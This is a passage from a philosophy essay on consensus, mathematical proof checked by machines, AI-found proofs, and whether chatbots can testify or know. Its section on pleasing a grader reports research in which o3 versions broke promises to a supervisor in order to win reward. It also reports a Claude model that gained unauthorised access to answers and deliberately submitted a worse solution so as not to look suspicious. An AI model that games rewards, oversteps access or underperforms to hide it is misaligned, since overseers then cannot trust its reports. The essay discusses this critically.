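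Solomon's standard gives sensible results here. In 1930 drift explained the fossils and matching rocks better than its rivals did, but it had no established mechanism, so geologists had good reason to disagree. American geologists rejected it too uniformly. By 1970 one theory had kept drift's successes and added many others, so a consensus was justified.

The case also supports Miller's condition about diversity. An outsider in 1930 who asked only American professors would have heard that drift was almost certainly false, but one who also asked du Toit would have learned that the question was open. Critics including Longino and Alison Wylie complain that Solomon does not explain how a community could achieve the distribution of support she recommends. Her standard also does not tell outsiders what to believe. They may reasonably trust the majority and still be glad that a few scientists,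 like those who looked for a toxin in the earlier example, are working on the alternative.

### Vickers's threshold of 95 per cent

In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) gives outsiders a simpler test. He argues that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He says no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* (2022) explains that he relies on scientists' opinions rather than the evidence itself because the evidence is often too extensive for any one scientist to master.

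In the 1970s, a sceptic about continental drift might have suspected that geologists had just followed one another into the new consensus. Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, an article by Vickers, points out that instruments have since measured the continents moving. This is a striking success because the measurements did not depend on what geologists thought.

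Nineteenth-century physics is the obvious counterexample, since nearly all physicists accepted theories that later proved false. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers answers that the community was not diverse enough to qualify, because at least 99 per cent of its members were men, mostly wealthy and from a few Western countries. He adds that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so they can be strict. This is consistent, but it weakens the historical evidence for his test. Few scientific communities were large, international and diverse before the middle of the twentieth century, so the claims that qualify have had little time to fail. If one in ten of them were false, and scientists would by now have exposed the false ones, there would still be about a 4 per cent chance that 30 independent claims had all survived. A perfect record for 30 claims would therefore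 be good evidence that most such claims are true, but not that all of them will last.

David Harker raised a related worry that even a more diverse community of geologists might have wrongly agreed that continents do not move. Vickers replies that this never happened, and that a more diverse community might have been more cautious. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín suspects that the reasoning is circular, because we decide how much diversity is enough by looking at claims that have lasted, and then use diversity to decide which claims will last. Vickers answers that we can know some claims are true without relying on diversity. Satellites, for example, can measure the movement of continents. Using such claims avoids the circularity, but a few cases can give only a rough idea of how much diversity is needed.

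It is also hard to find out whether 95 per cent of scientists agree on a claim. Vickers wants to set up an institute to survey them, but Coda Story reports that a trial question about the colour of grass produced almost worthless data, because respondents disagreed about whether grass has a colour. Clearer questions work better. When Vickers asked an audience of philosophers of science in 2023 whether science had established beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, more than 95 per cent said yes. He suggests that outsiders without a survey check whether specialists still debate the claim at their conferences. But if scientists began to aim for 95 per cent agreement, they might put pressure on dissenters, which would make the figure less informative.

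Vickers's test works best for claims that leave out details. "Smoking causes cancer" can remain true after almost any discovery about how smoking does so. People who need to know the size of a risk or the right dose of a drug will often want a more specific claim, one that fewer than 95 per cent of specialists would call a fact.

### Honest dissent and manufactured doubt

In 2004 Oreskes reported that she had examined 928 abstracts of papers on climate change and found none that rejected the view that human activity was warming the Earth. This showed that dissent was almost absent from the research literature, though not that every paper endorsed the view, since about a quarter of the abstracts took no position. Many members of the public still thought that scientists were divided.

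Some dissenters had honest doubts. The physicist Richard Muller suspected that poorly placed weather stations and the growth of cities had distorted temperature records. He and his colleagues reanalysed the data. A foundation run by Charles Koch, whose company had large interests in oil, paid for part of the work. They found that the warming was real, and in 2012 Muller announced that he now thought humans were almost entirely responsible for it. His funding was a reason for caution, but he had asked a question the data could answer and accepted an answer he had not expected.

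In 1998, oil industry representatives and their allies drafted a plan that defined victory partly as getting average citizens to recognise uncertainties in climate science. By that definition, the plan could succeed without anyone discovering anything about the climate. Cigarette companies had used the same strategy for decades, paying for research and publicity that kept the dangers of smoking in dispute.

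Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed that dissent is harmful if it breaks accepted scientific standards, protects producers at the public's expense, and disputes an established view whose wrongful rejection would have severe consequences. This fits the dissent promoted by the tobacco and oil industries. But de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann point out that people who deny the safety of childhood vaccines harm the producers' interests, so outsiders cannot recognise all harmful dissent by asking whether an industry gains from it. How dissenters respond when someone answers them is usually more informative. Muller changed his mind, which people campaigning to keep the public uncertain would not do.

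Outsiders also need to check exactly what scientists disagree about. Climate scientists have long debated how much changes in clouds will add to warming, which affects predictions of how hot the Earth will get. This debate gives no reason to doubt that people are causing the warming, although campaigners have often presented it as if it did.

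## Mathematical proof: acceptance by people and checking by machines

Most people have to take climate scientists' word for what the evidence shows. A mathematical proof seems different, because anyone who can follow it has all the evidence for its conclusion. For example, every odd number is one more than twice a whole number, so two odd numbers always add up to an even one:

(2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1)

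Crusoe could work this out alone, and it is hard to see what anyone else's approval would add. Kusch could answer that the rules of algebra exist only in communities, but, as with checkmate, that does not mean a community must approve each use of them.

The longer a proof is, the more reason there is to have other people check it. If a mathematician gets one step in 1,000 wrong, and her errors are independent, a ten-step proof will be free of errors about 99 per cent of the time, but a 2,000-step proof only about 14 per cent. Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that mathematicians do not fully trust a new proof at first. They become more confident each time they go over it, more confident still when their friends approve, and most confident when the whole learned world agrees.

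### Proof as a social process

The computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis developed a similar idea in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). A mathematician who thinks she has proved something explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and sends it to a journal. If the theorem interests people, they simplify the proof, generalise it and use it in their own work. De Millo and his colleagues argued that a proof deserves confidence only after it has gone through this process.

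In one of their examples, two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's, though each had every reason to look for one. A third group then produced another proof that supported the Americans, and the Japanese group went back to reconsider.

De Millo and his colleagues attacked program verification, the attempt to prove mathematically that a computer program does what it should. Such proofs are long and tedious, so they expected nobody to discuss, simplify or reuse them. They concluded that these proofs could never earn the trust that people place in theorems.

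The computer scientist Leslie Lamport objected that a theorem either follows from the axioms or does not, and that an election cannot settle which. The philosopher James Fetzer also argued in 1988 that social acceptance does not make a proof valid. The history of the four-colour theorem supports them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a purported proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a flaw. The theorem is true, but Kempe's argument did not prove it, even while mathematicians accepted it. Still, Kempe had missed the flaw himself, so De Millo and his colleagues were right that mathematicians need one another to check their work.

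### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent, of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the problem to about 5,000 arrangements and ruled them out by using a computer to solve about 100,000 smaller problems.

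The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof to a team of twelve referees. After several years they said they were 99 per cent certain that it was correct, but could not certify it because they could not check all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

Most scientists would be happy with 99 per cent certainty, but mathematicians build on one another's theorems, so small doubts add up. Hales therefore led a project to check his proof with proof assistants, programs that mechanically check each step of a formally written proof. The team finished in 2014. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and runs to some 500,000 lines.

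If only a flawless argument can give knowledge, Hales did not know the result in 1998, because he later found and corrected errors in his original proof. That standard seems too strict, since he could repair the errors without changing his approach. The formal proof gave him and everyone else much better evidence, without getting more referees to agree.

### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor such that a + b = c. Take each prime that divides any of the three, and multiply these primes together, using each only once. The product, d, is usually larger than c. For 4 + 11 = 15, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 11, so d is 330. But for 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so d is only 30. The conjecture is that c can rarely be much bigger than d. More exactly, for every ε > 0, only finitely many such sums satisfy:

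c > d^(1 + ε)

In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, which ran to about 500 pages and used a new theory that hardly anyone could follow. In *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, O'Neil (2012) argued that Mochizuki had not yet proved the conjecture, whether or not his reasoning was sound. In her view proof is a social construct, so an argument that convinces only its author is not a proof, and the author is responsible for convincing others.

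O'Neil is right that other mathematicians had no duty to believe Mochizuki or to spend years studying his papers. But her definition implies that 500 pages could fail to be a proof one year and become one the next, without anyone changing a word, because some readers had come to understand them. She could reply that the word "explanation" works this way too. Even so, the conclusion would follow from the axioms in both years or in neither.

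In 2018 two German mathematicians, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki. They concluded that a crucial step, Corollary 3.12, had a gap that he could not easily repair. He replied that they had misunderstood the theory by treating different objects as the same. In 2021 a journal run by Mochizuki's institute published the proof. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Most specialists remained unconvinced, and *Claude一口气连破8大世纪猜想，横扫数论界* (鹭羽, 2026) describes the dispute as still unresolved.

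The mathematician Frank Calegari complained in 2017 that abc was a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else. Public knowledge can vary by place in this way, just as California may officially recognize that a chemical causes cancer when Montana does not. But whether Corollary 3.12 follows from Mochizuki's definitions does not depend on where mathematicians assess it.

In December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture with the help of the company's AI model Claude. *Levent Alpöge* (Hunt, 2026) reports that he released 41 files stating his results for the proof assistant Lean, but not complete proofs. Until he publishes the proofs, other mathematicians have to rely on his testimony. His record is a good reason to take it seriously. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson,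 2026) recounts that in November he used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with a Lean proof of 17.4 million lines.

A separate proof of abc would not show that Mochizuki's was valid. If his has the gap that Scholze and Stix described, the separate proof would mean that he had held a true belief for a faulty reason, as Kempe did.

### What a proof assistant checks

A Lean user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Users can take many definitions and results from mathlib, a shared library that, according to Hales, has nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 700 contributors.

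If the kernel is correct and nobody has added an extra assumption, the proof establishes the statement exactly as written. People still have to judge whether that is the statement they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If someone writes this in Lean for all natural numbers, the formal statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

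That mistake is harmless, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, Lean would accept a short proof, since no number meets both conditions. The proof would be valid, but it would not prove Fermat's theorem.

Such checks have become a large task. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on open problems. Xena found that Lean code accompanied 290 of the theorems, but that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. In one paper on a problem from 1960, for instance, the code covered only a corollary. Three papers without Lean code contained a sign error, and OpenAI withdrew them.

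Sometimes even the statement is too long to check easily. Another company, Axiom, has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena reported no known case of anyone carefully checking them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, so nobody could prove it complete.

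Running the check can also require help. After formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, Anthropic asked Xena's author, Kevin Buzzard, to look at it. His computer ran out of memory, so he could run the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can have faults too, and its developers had to fix one in 2026.

De Millo and his colleagues were therefore half right. Nobody will read the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis for interest, since reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. Yet mathematicians have excellent reason to trust it, and De Millo and his colleagues thought that was impossible for a proof nobody reads. But mathematicians came to trust mathlib's definitions much as the three described, because hundreds of people have read them and used them in other work.

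### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The problem 3-SAT is to decide whether n true-or-false variables can be set so that they meet every condition on a list. Each condition specifies values for three variables and is met if at least one of them has its specified value. Trying all the assignments takes 2ⁿ attempts, so every extra variable doubles the work. Cleverer methods were faster, but all of them took time that grew like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no method can avoid this exponential growth. Researchers then proved that many other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true.

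On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted it. Apart from constants and smaller factors, the new algorithm takes time:

2^(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction that multiplies n eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 when n is 65,536 and still one half when n is 2²⁵⁶, more variables than any computer could store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves this bound simply tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The result has no direct practical use, but it removes the assumption on which all those hardness results depended.

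OpenAI also released a Lean proof, for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider checked the formal statement and found that it expressed the intended claim. He did not assess the proof, which the proof assistant checked. Someone who trusts both Szeider and the proof assistant can know that the hypothesis is false without understanding the algorithm, much as Hardwig's physicists rely on measurements they could not have made.

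Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the next day. According to its provenance note, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after producing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. This proof also has a Lean version. The website that hosts the paper labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

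By 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that aimed for simplicity rather than the best bound. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. Fortnow had not verified the result himself but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis had been refuted. OpenAI had meanwhile arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study the proof.

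### Checking a proof without understanding it

People could check proofs without understanding them long before 2026. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985 he spent many hours on a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it, but Fortnow had none. He says he really understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof.

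Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a computer, and their proof was controversial. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy came less from doubt about the theorem than from a wish to understand why it was true.

AI proofs have made this gap much wider. One of OpenAI's October papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* the next day that there was a Lean proof but apparently nobody yet understood it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him the paper was so badly written that people could not read it without AI help.

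A theorem can therefore be checked without a shared understanding of why it is true, but the check can make that understanding easier to reach. A reader who knows that a proof is correct can look for its main idea without worrying that a mistake on page 40 will make the effort worthless. In the case of 3-SAT, understanding began to spread within days. By late November, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, had outlined the argument for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026).

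### Explaining a proof on video

STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 to deal with authors who do not understand their own papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding the problem or the field. STOC expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and later listed 1,665.

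Each submission to STOC now needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the results, the main ideas and the difficulties. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author must appear and give the talk. According to the conference's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

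The conference could thus reject a correct proof of an important theorem because its author explained it badly. Acceptance isn't meant only to certify truth. Researchers also come to STOC to learn from one another, and they learn little from a speaker who cannot answer basic questions. The rules also require every author to be human and to take responsibility for the paper.

A video is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse a script that an AI wrote, and nobody can interrupt. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty recommends a harder test for hiring. They suggest that committees consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test thoroughly how well the candidate understands them, for example with a blackboard talk.

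### When people first knew that the hypothesis was false

Claude had produced the core algorithm by 16 October, but whether Claude knew anything depends partly on whether AI systems have beliefs. The first person to know was presumably a researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI, some time before the announcement on 26 October. On a reliabilist view, that person could have known the result just by understanding the formal statement and seeing Lean accept a proof of it, because such checks are very rarely wrong.

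Locke would have called this only a probable opinion, since the researcher might not have followed the proof. By that standard, Hales did not know his own theorem either, because he could not have followed all of the computer's calculations. Kusch would require at least one other person to agree, which could have happened the same afternoon. Longino would wait until the claim had survived criticism, which Impagliazzo and his colleagues had only just begun in late October.

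Suppose both companies had kept their results secret. Their researchers would still have had a machine-checked proof, while everyone else went on proving theorems that assumed the hypothesis. It would be odd to say that the researchers were as ignorant as everyone else. But the result would not have become public knowledge, as it actually did in about two days. By 28 October Fortnow was already writing about the hypothesis as settled.

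## AI systems as sources of testimony and as knowers

A mathematician who doubts an AI-written proof can have a proof assistant check it. Most of what AI systems tell people comes with no such check. A parent who asks a chatbot whether a child's rash needs a doctor gets a few confident paragraphs and has to decide whether to believe them.

Chatbots run on large language models, programs that developers train first to predict the next word in huge quantities of human writing and then to give good answers. Much of what a chatbot produces therefore comes from things people wrote, but it may not repeat any one author's statement, so it is unclear whose word the parent would be taking.

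### Track records

Reductionists will ask what reasons the parent has to think the answer is reliable. The obvious reason is past accuracy, but *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus 2025) argues that this is hard to use as evidence. Companies keep adjusting their systems, and accuracy varies with the topic and the wording of the question. If a chatbot stops giving an answer that people ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer.

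These are good reasons to distrust a single figure for how often a chatbot is right, but they count less against narrower figures. A hospital, for example, can test one version of a system on the kinds of cases it sees, and test it again after each update.

Style is a less reliable sign of knowledge than it used to be. As Magnus points out, people who can write like physicists usually know some physics, because they tend to learn both together. A chatbot can write like a physicist whether or not what it says is true. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no way of doing. Many newer systems can search databases, but a lawyer still needs to check whether the system did so this time, most simply by opening the cases.

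It also helps if a system shows which of its answers are doubtful. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. It could be perfectly calibrated by giving every answer with 90 per cent confidence, but nobody could use that to find the errors. If it instead marks 150 answers as doubtful, including 80 of the wrong ones, only 20 of the other 850, or about 2 per cent, are wrong.

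*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested how language models' confidence changes when they receive evidence. The models were confident and accurate when given correct evidence, but responded inconsistently to conflicting evidence. Irrelevant evidence made them less confident, although by Bayes's theorem it should have made no difference. Newer models may do better, but the result shows why a hearer should test a system's expressions of confidence before relying on them.

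DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions, but not a credible ordinary testifier, whichever of the main theories of testimony one accepts. This is surprising, since people usually give an expert's word more weight than a stranger's. It makes more sense if people can test expertise in one subject, while ordinary conversation covers subjects in which nobody has tested the system.

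### Learning to please a grader

For an AI system, Fricker's question of whether a speaker is sincere becomes whether training has taught the system to say what is true or what earns approval. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a system's attempts at many tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A system whose goal is to do the task well and one whose goal is a high score will behave identically as long as the grader rewards good work.

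Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

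The models came from different stages of training for OpenAI's o3, and the model's beliefs about the grader mattered much more late in training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time if they said that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent.

These versions had received no safety training, and the trend appeared in only some of the coding and alignment tests. The experiment also measured broken promises rather than false statements of fact. But Højmark and colleagues cite a case closer to testimony, from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

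Relying on an AI system's track record is a problem if the system seeks approval, because people compile track records from questions whose answers somebody can check. Such a system has a reason to be accurate on those questions but to say whatever looks right on the others. Good results on checkable questions could therefore mislead people about the rest. Developers can check some answers without warning, but this works only if the system cannot tell which ones they will check. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such tests.

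### Default trust and responsibility

Non-reductionists need a reason to extend the default right to trust from people to chatbots. Reid's grounds do not apply to chatbots, because he appeals to human nature and a chatbot's tendencies depend on how a company trained it. Burge's argument that intelligible statements indicate a rational source seems to extend more easily, since chatbots' answers are intelligible. The rational source might be the people who wrote the training text, but a model can combine their words into a statement that none of them made or would accept.

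A default right to trust chatbots would therefore need its own basis. The best candidate is probably that current systems are mostly right about everyday matters, much as Fricker's defaults depend on most people being right about their own names. If so, users could lose that right when a company releases a worse version, even if they noticed no difference.

On the assurance view, a hearer may believe a claim because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, use a similar idea to argue that a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe anything unless a person accepts responsibility for it. Their argument, which draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, runs roughly as follows:

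1. To assert something is to act, and to take on responsibility for defending what one has said.
2. Machines cannot be morally responsible for anything they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So their outputs justify belief only if one or more people stand behind them.

Sparrow and Flenady defend the second premise by arguing that nobody could tell whether a machine felt remorse, since it lacks an expressive face and body. They add that readers who have other reasons for denying that machines are responsible can accept the rest of the argument.

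The last step is the weakest, because something that cannot assert can still be good evidence. If a hiker compares an old thermometer with no maker's name against a good one a hundred times and the readings always match, the hiker has an excellent reason to believe the old one, even though nobody vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady make a stronger case about what users lose. A parent who follows a doctor's bad advice can complain to the doctor, but if the advice came from a chatbot, it may be unclear whether anyone is accountable for it.

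### Informant, instrument or something new

Craig distinguished informants, who tell an inquirer something, from mere sources of information, such as a barking dog. Faria (2024), in *Can Conversational AIs Testify?*, summarises the orthodox argument that chatbots are at most instruments, like thermometers. On this argument, a speaker who testifies must believe what it says, intend to testify and be a responsible agent, and chatbots do not meet these conditions. The first condition is doubtful, since Stella, a teacher in Lackey's example, seems to testify about evolution without believing in it. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) treats assertion as one way of passing on knowledge, and allows that very young children may pass it on in a different way.

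Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, observes that people already treat chatbots as informants. They argue with a chatbot's answers, accept its corrections and get annoyed when it is evasive, none of which they do with a thermometer. This behaviour doesn't show that chatbots are informants, since people also get angry at printers. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) argued that chatbot output is fake testimony, because it imitates an act of communication without being one. An imitation can still be informative, as a parrot would be if it said "the kettle's boiling" only when the kettle was boiling.

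Petruzella's main complaint is that people trust chatbots about history and law but dismiss whatever they say about their own inner states. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) offers a principled reason for the difference. A statement is evidence for what it reports only if it is about the right thing and that thing helped to cause it. A witness's report of rain is evidence because the rain helped to cause the report.

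Šekrst traced where small language models get their statements about being conscious or not. Standard denials were almost absent from the vast text the models first learned from, but common in the much smaller set of dialogues that developers chose for later training. A model that denies being conscious may therefore be repeating what its developers selected, and the same would be true of a model trained to say it is conscious. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), so the largest systems could differ. A chatbot's statements about the Battle of Hastings also come from its training text, but that text goes back, through historians and chroniclers, to the battle.

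Other philosophers think that neither "informant" nor "instrument" fits AI systems. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) proposes a separate category of AI-testimony. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) doubts that new categories help much and suggests reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers while keeping track of the differences. Physicists similarly model gas molecules as tiny billiard balls while knowing that they aren't. One difference between AI systems and human testifiers is that language models tend to flatter their users.

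Bell's suggestion is useful because the label does not settle whether the parent can gain knowledge. It matters more whether the answer is reliably connected to the facts. If the chatbot's answer about the rash comes from sound medical research, and would probably have been different if the research had found otherwise, the parent can learn from it as Stella's pupils learn from her. On a reliabilist view, that may be enough. A reductionist would add that the parent needs some reason to think the connection exists.

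### What researchers thought in 2024

A chatbot could pass on knowledge without having any, as a book does. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, whether language models know things.

| Question | Group | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | Philosophers | 11% | 54% |
| | Computer scientists | 34% | 31% |
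| Could they in theory? | Philosophers | 24% | 33% |
| | Computer scientists | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or gave no clear answer. The survey was small (11 per cent of the philosophers was about six people) and concerned the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. Only 22 per cent of the philosophers and 7 per cent of the computer scientists disagreed that non-human entities can know things, so most of those who doubted that language models know anything must have had a more specific objection.

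### Belief

On the traditional analysis, an AI system knows something only if it believes it. Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, argue that belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states, so it is a category mistake to say that a language model knows anything. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion from how the models work. A model repeatedly calculates how likely each possible next word is and picks one, which they describe as a walk through a network of words where nothing distinguishes a true continuation from a false one.

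Describing a language model as a predictor of the next word may be accurate but incomplete. One could describe a person's brain as cells passing signals to one another, without mentioning beliefs, but the person would still have them. To predict the next word well, a model may have to represent what the words are about. Magnus describes an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. The model learned to suggest mostly legal moves, and the researchers found strong evidence that it represented the state of the board. Mugleston, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models*, argue that the internal representations of language models are best described as knowledge.

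Magnus replies that a chatbot learns from all kinds of writing, so any model it has of a game such as Othello is part of its model of language, where Shakespeare's *Othello* might interfere. Such interference is a reason to expect mistakes, but not clearly a reason to deny that the chatbot represents the board, since people also get distracted.

Another test is whether a system's answers fit together. Fierro and colleagues asked a small model, Llama-3-8B, about platypuses. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. On the strictest definition the researchers considered, believing something requires believing everything that follows from it and nothing that contradicts it, so the model did not believe, and therefore did not know, that platypuses are mammals. But hardly anyone could meet this standard. A person who believes the axioms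 of arithmetic does not believe every theorem that follows from them, and plenty of people would give the same three answers about platypuses.

Beliefs should also be fairly stable. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) describes ways of talking models out of what they have said. A user might insist that the model is only repeating a learned pattern, or demand that it choose between trusting its training texts and trusting the user. In some conversations, a model changed its position after an appeal to trust, without any new evidence. An answer abandoned so easily is hardly a settled conviction, so it might be reasonable to count a model as believing only what it maintains under such pressure.

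Belief seems to require an internal state that represents how things are and guides behaviour fairly consistently. It cannot require speech or the ability to explain oneself if a squirrel can know where its nuts are. Some AI systems plausibly have internal states of this kind about some subjects, but anyone who thinks belief requires consciousness will want much more evidence.

### Truth and justification

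The truth condition is the easiest to meet, because a statement is true or false regardless of who or what produces it. The traditional analysis doesn't require the believer to care about truth, so a pupil who wants only a good mark can still know that seven eights are 56. Magnus's objection that chatbots have no concern for the truth therefore doesn't show that they fail this condition.

The experiment with o3 gives more reason to doubt a system's testimony than its knowledge, because a system that aims at the grader's approval may, like the pupil, know the right answer and say something else. This does not hold if knowledge must, by definition, come from a virtuous desire for truth. In Fierro and colleagues' survey, 62 per cent of the philosophers agreed with a definition of roughly this kind.

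Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models come close to justification as reliabilists understand it, but lack reflective justification, which involves understanding why something is true. On this account, the models only pass on information that people have already established. This description fits an answer about the date of a battle, but not the algorithm for 3-SAT that Claude found in October 2026, because nobody had established it beforehand.

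Internalists may ask whether an AI system can give its reasons. Many systems now write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them, and that written reasoning often does not match the final action. People also misreport their reasons. If Srinivasan's Nour can know something without being able to give reasons for it, a system's inability to give reasons is not enough to show that it lacks knowledge.

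### Three kinds of isolation

Calling an AI system isolated without saying what it is isolated from can be misleading. A system can be isolated in its origin, in its operation or in how people check its results.

A system isolated in origin develops without learning from what others have said. A program that learns chess only by playing against itself comes close, although somebody gave it the rules. A language model is at the opposite extreme, because nearly everything it starts with comes from people's words. In this respect it is like the adult Crusoe, who brought a language and an education to the island.

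An AI system in operation is isolated if it can receive no new information about its subject. Crusoe can look at the sea, but a model with no search tool or sensors has only its training and whatever the user types. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, explains why this matters. Suppose a report says that a sample contains 3.2 milligrams of lead. If a laboratory instrument produced the figure, technicians can recalibrate the instrument and repeat the measurement. If a language model produced it only because such figures are common in laboratory reports, the sentence has the same meaning and may be true, but the lead in the sample had no influence on it. Training can preserve the effects of people's past corrections, but it cannot correct a mistake about something that happened after training.

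A system is isolated in checking when nothing independent examines its results. Reynolds's example of a remedy is a model that writes a program, runs it and revises the code when a test fails. The test provides a check without involving another person. But if the model also wrote the test, the test may contain the same mistake as the code.

A strict reductionist has reason to deny that a language model isolated in operation knows anything about the world. The reductionist condition in the Stanford Encyclopedia requires reasons for trusting testimony that do not themselves rest on testimony. A person can check a report of snow by looking out of the window, but such a model has never observed anything. It can compare what thousands of authors say, and their agreement may be good evidence if they wrote independently, but the model has only more testimony that they did. A non-reductionist can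 let the model start by trusting its training text, as a child starts by trusting its parents, but the model would still have to deal with the many contradictions in the text.

### A discovery nobody has reviewed

Suppose an AI system runs a laboratory alone over a weekend. On Saturday it finds that a compound kills a dangerous bacterium. It confirms this with a second method and stores the result, which nobody reads until Monday. If we grant, for the sake of argument, that the system has beliefs, did it know on Saturday that the compound works?

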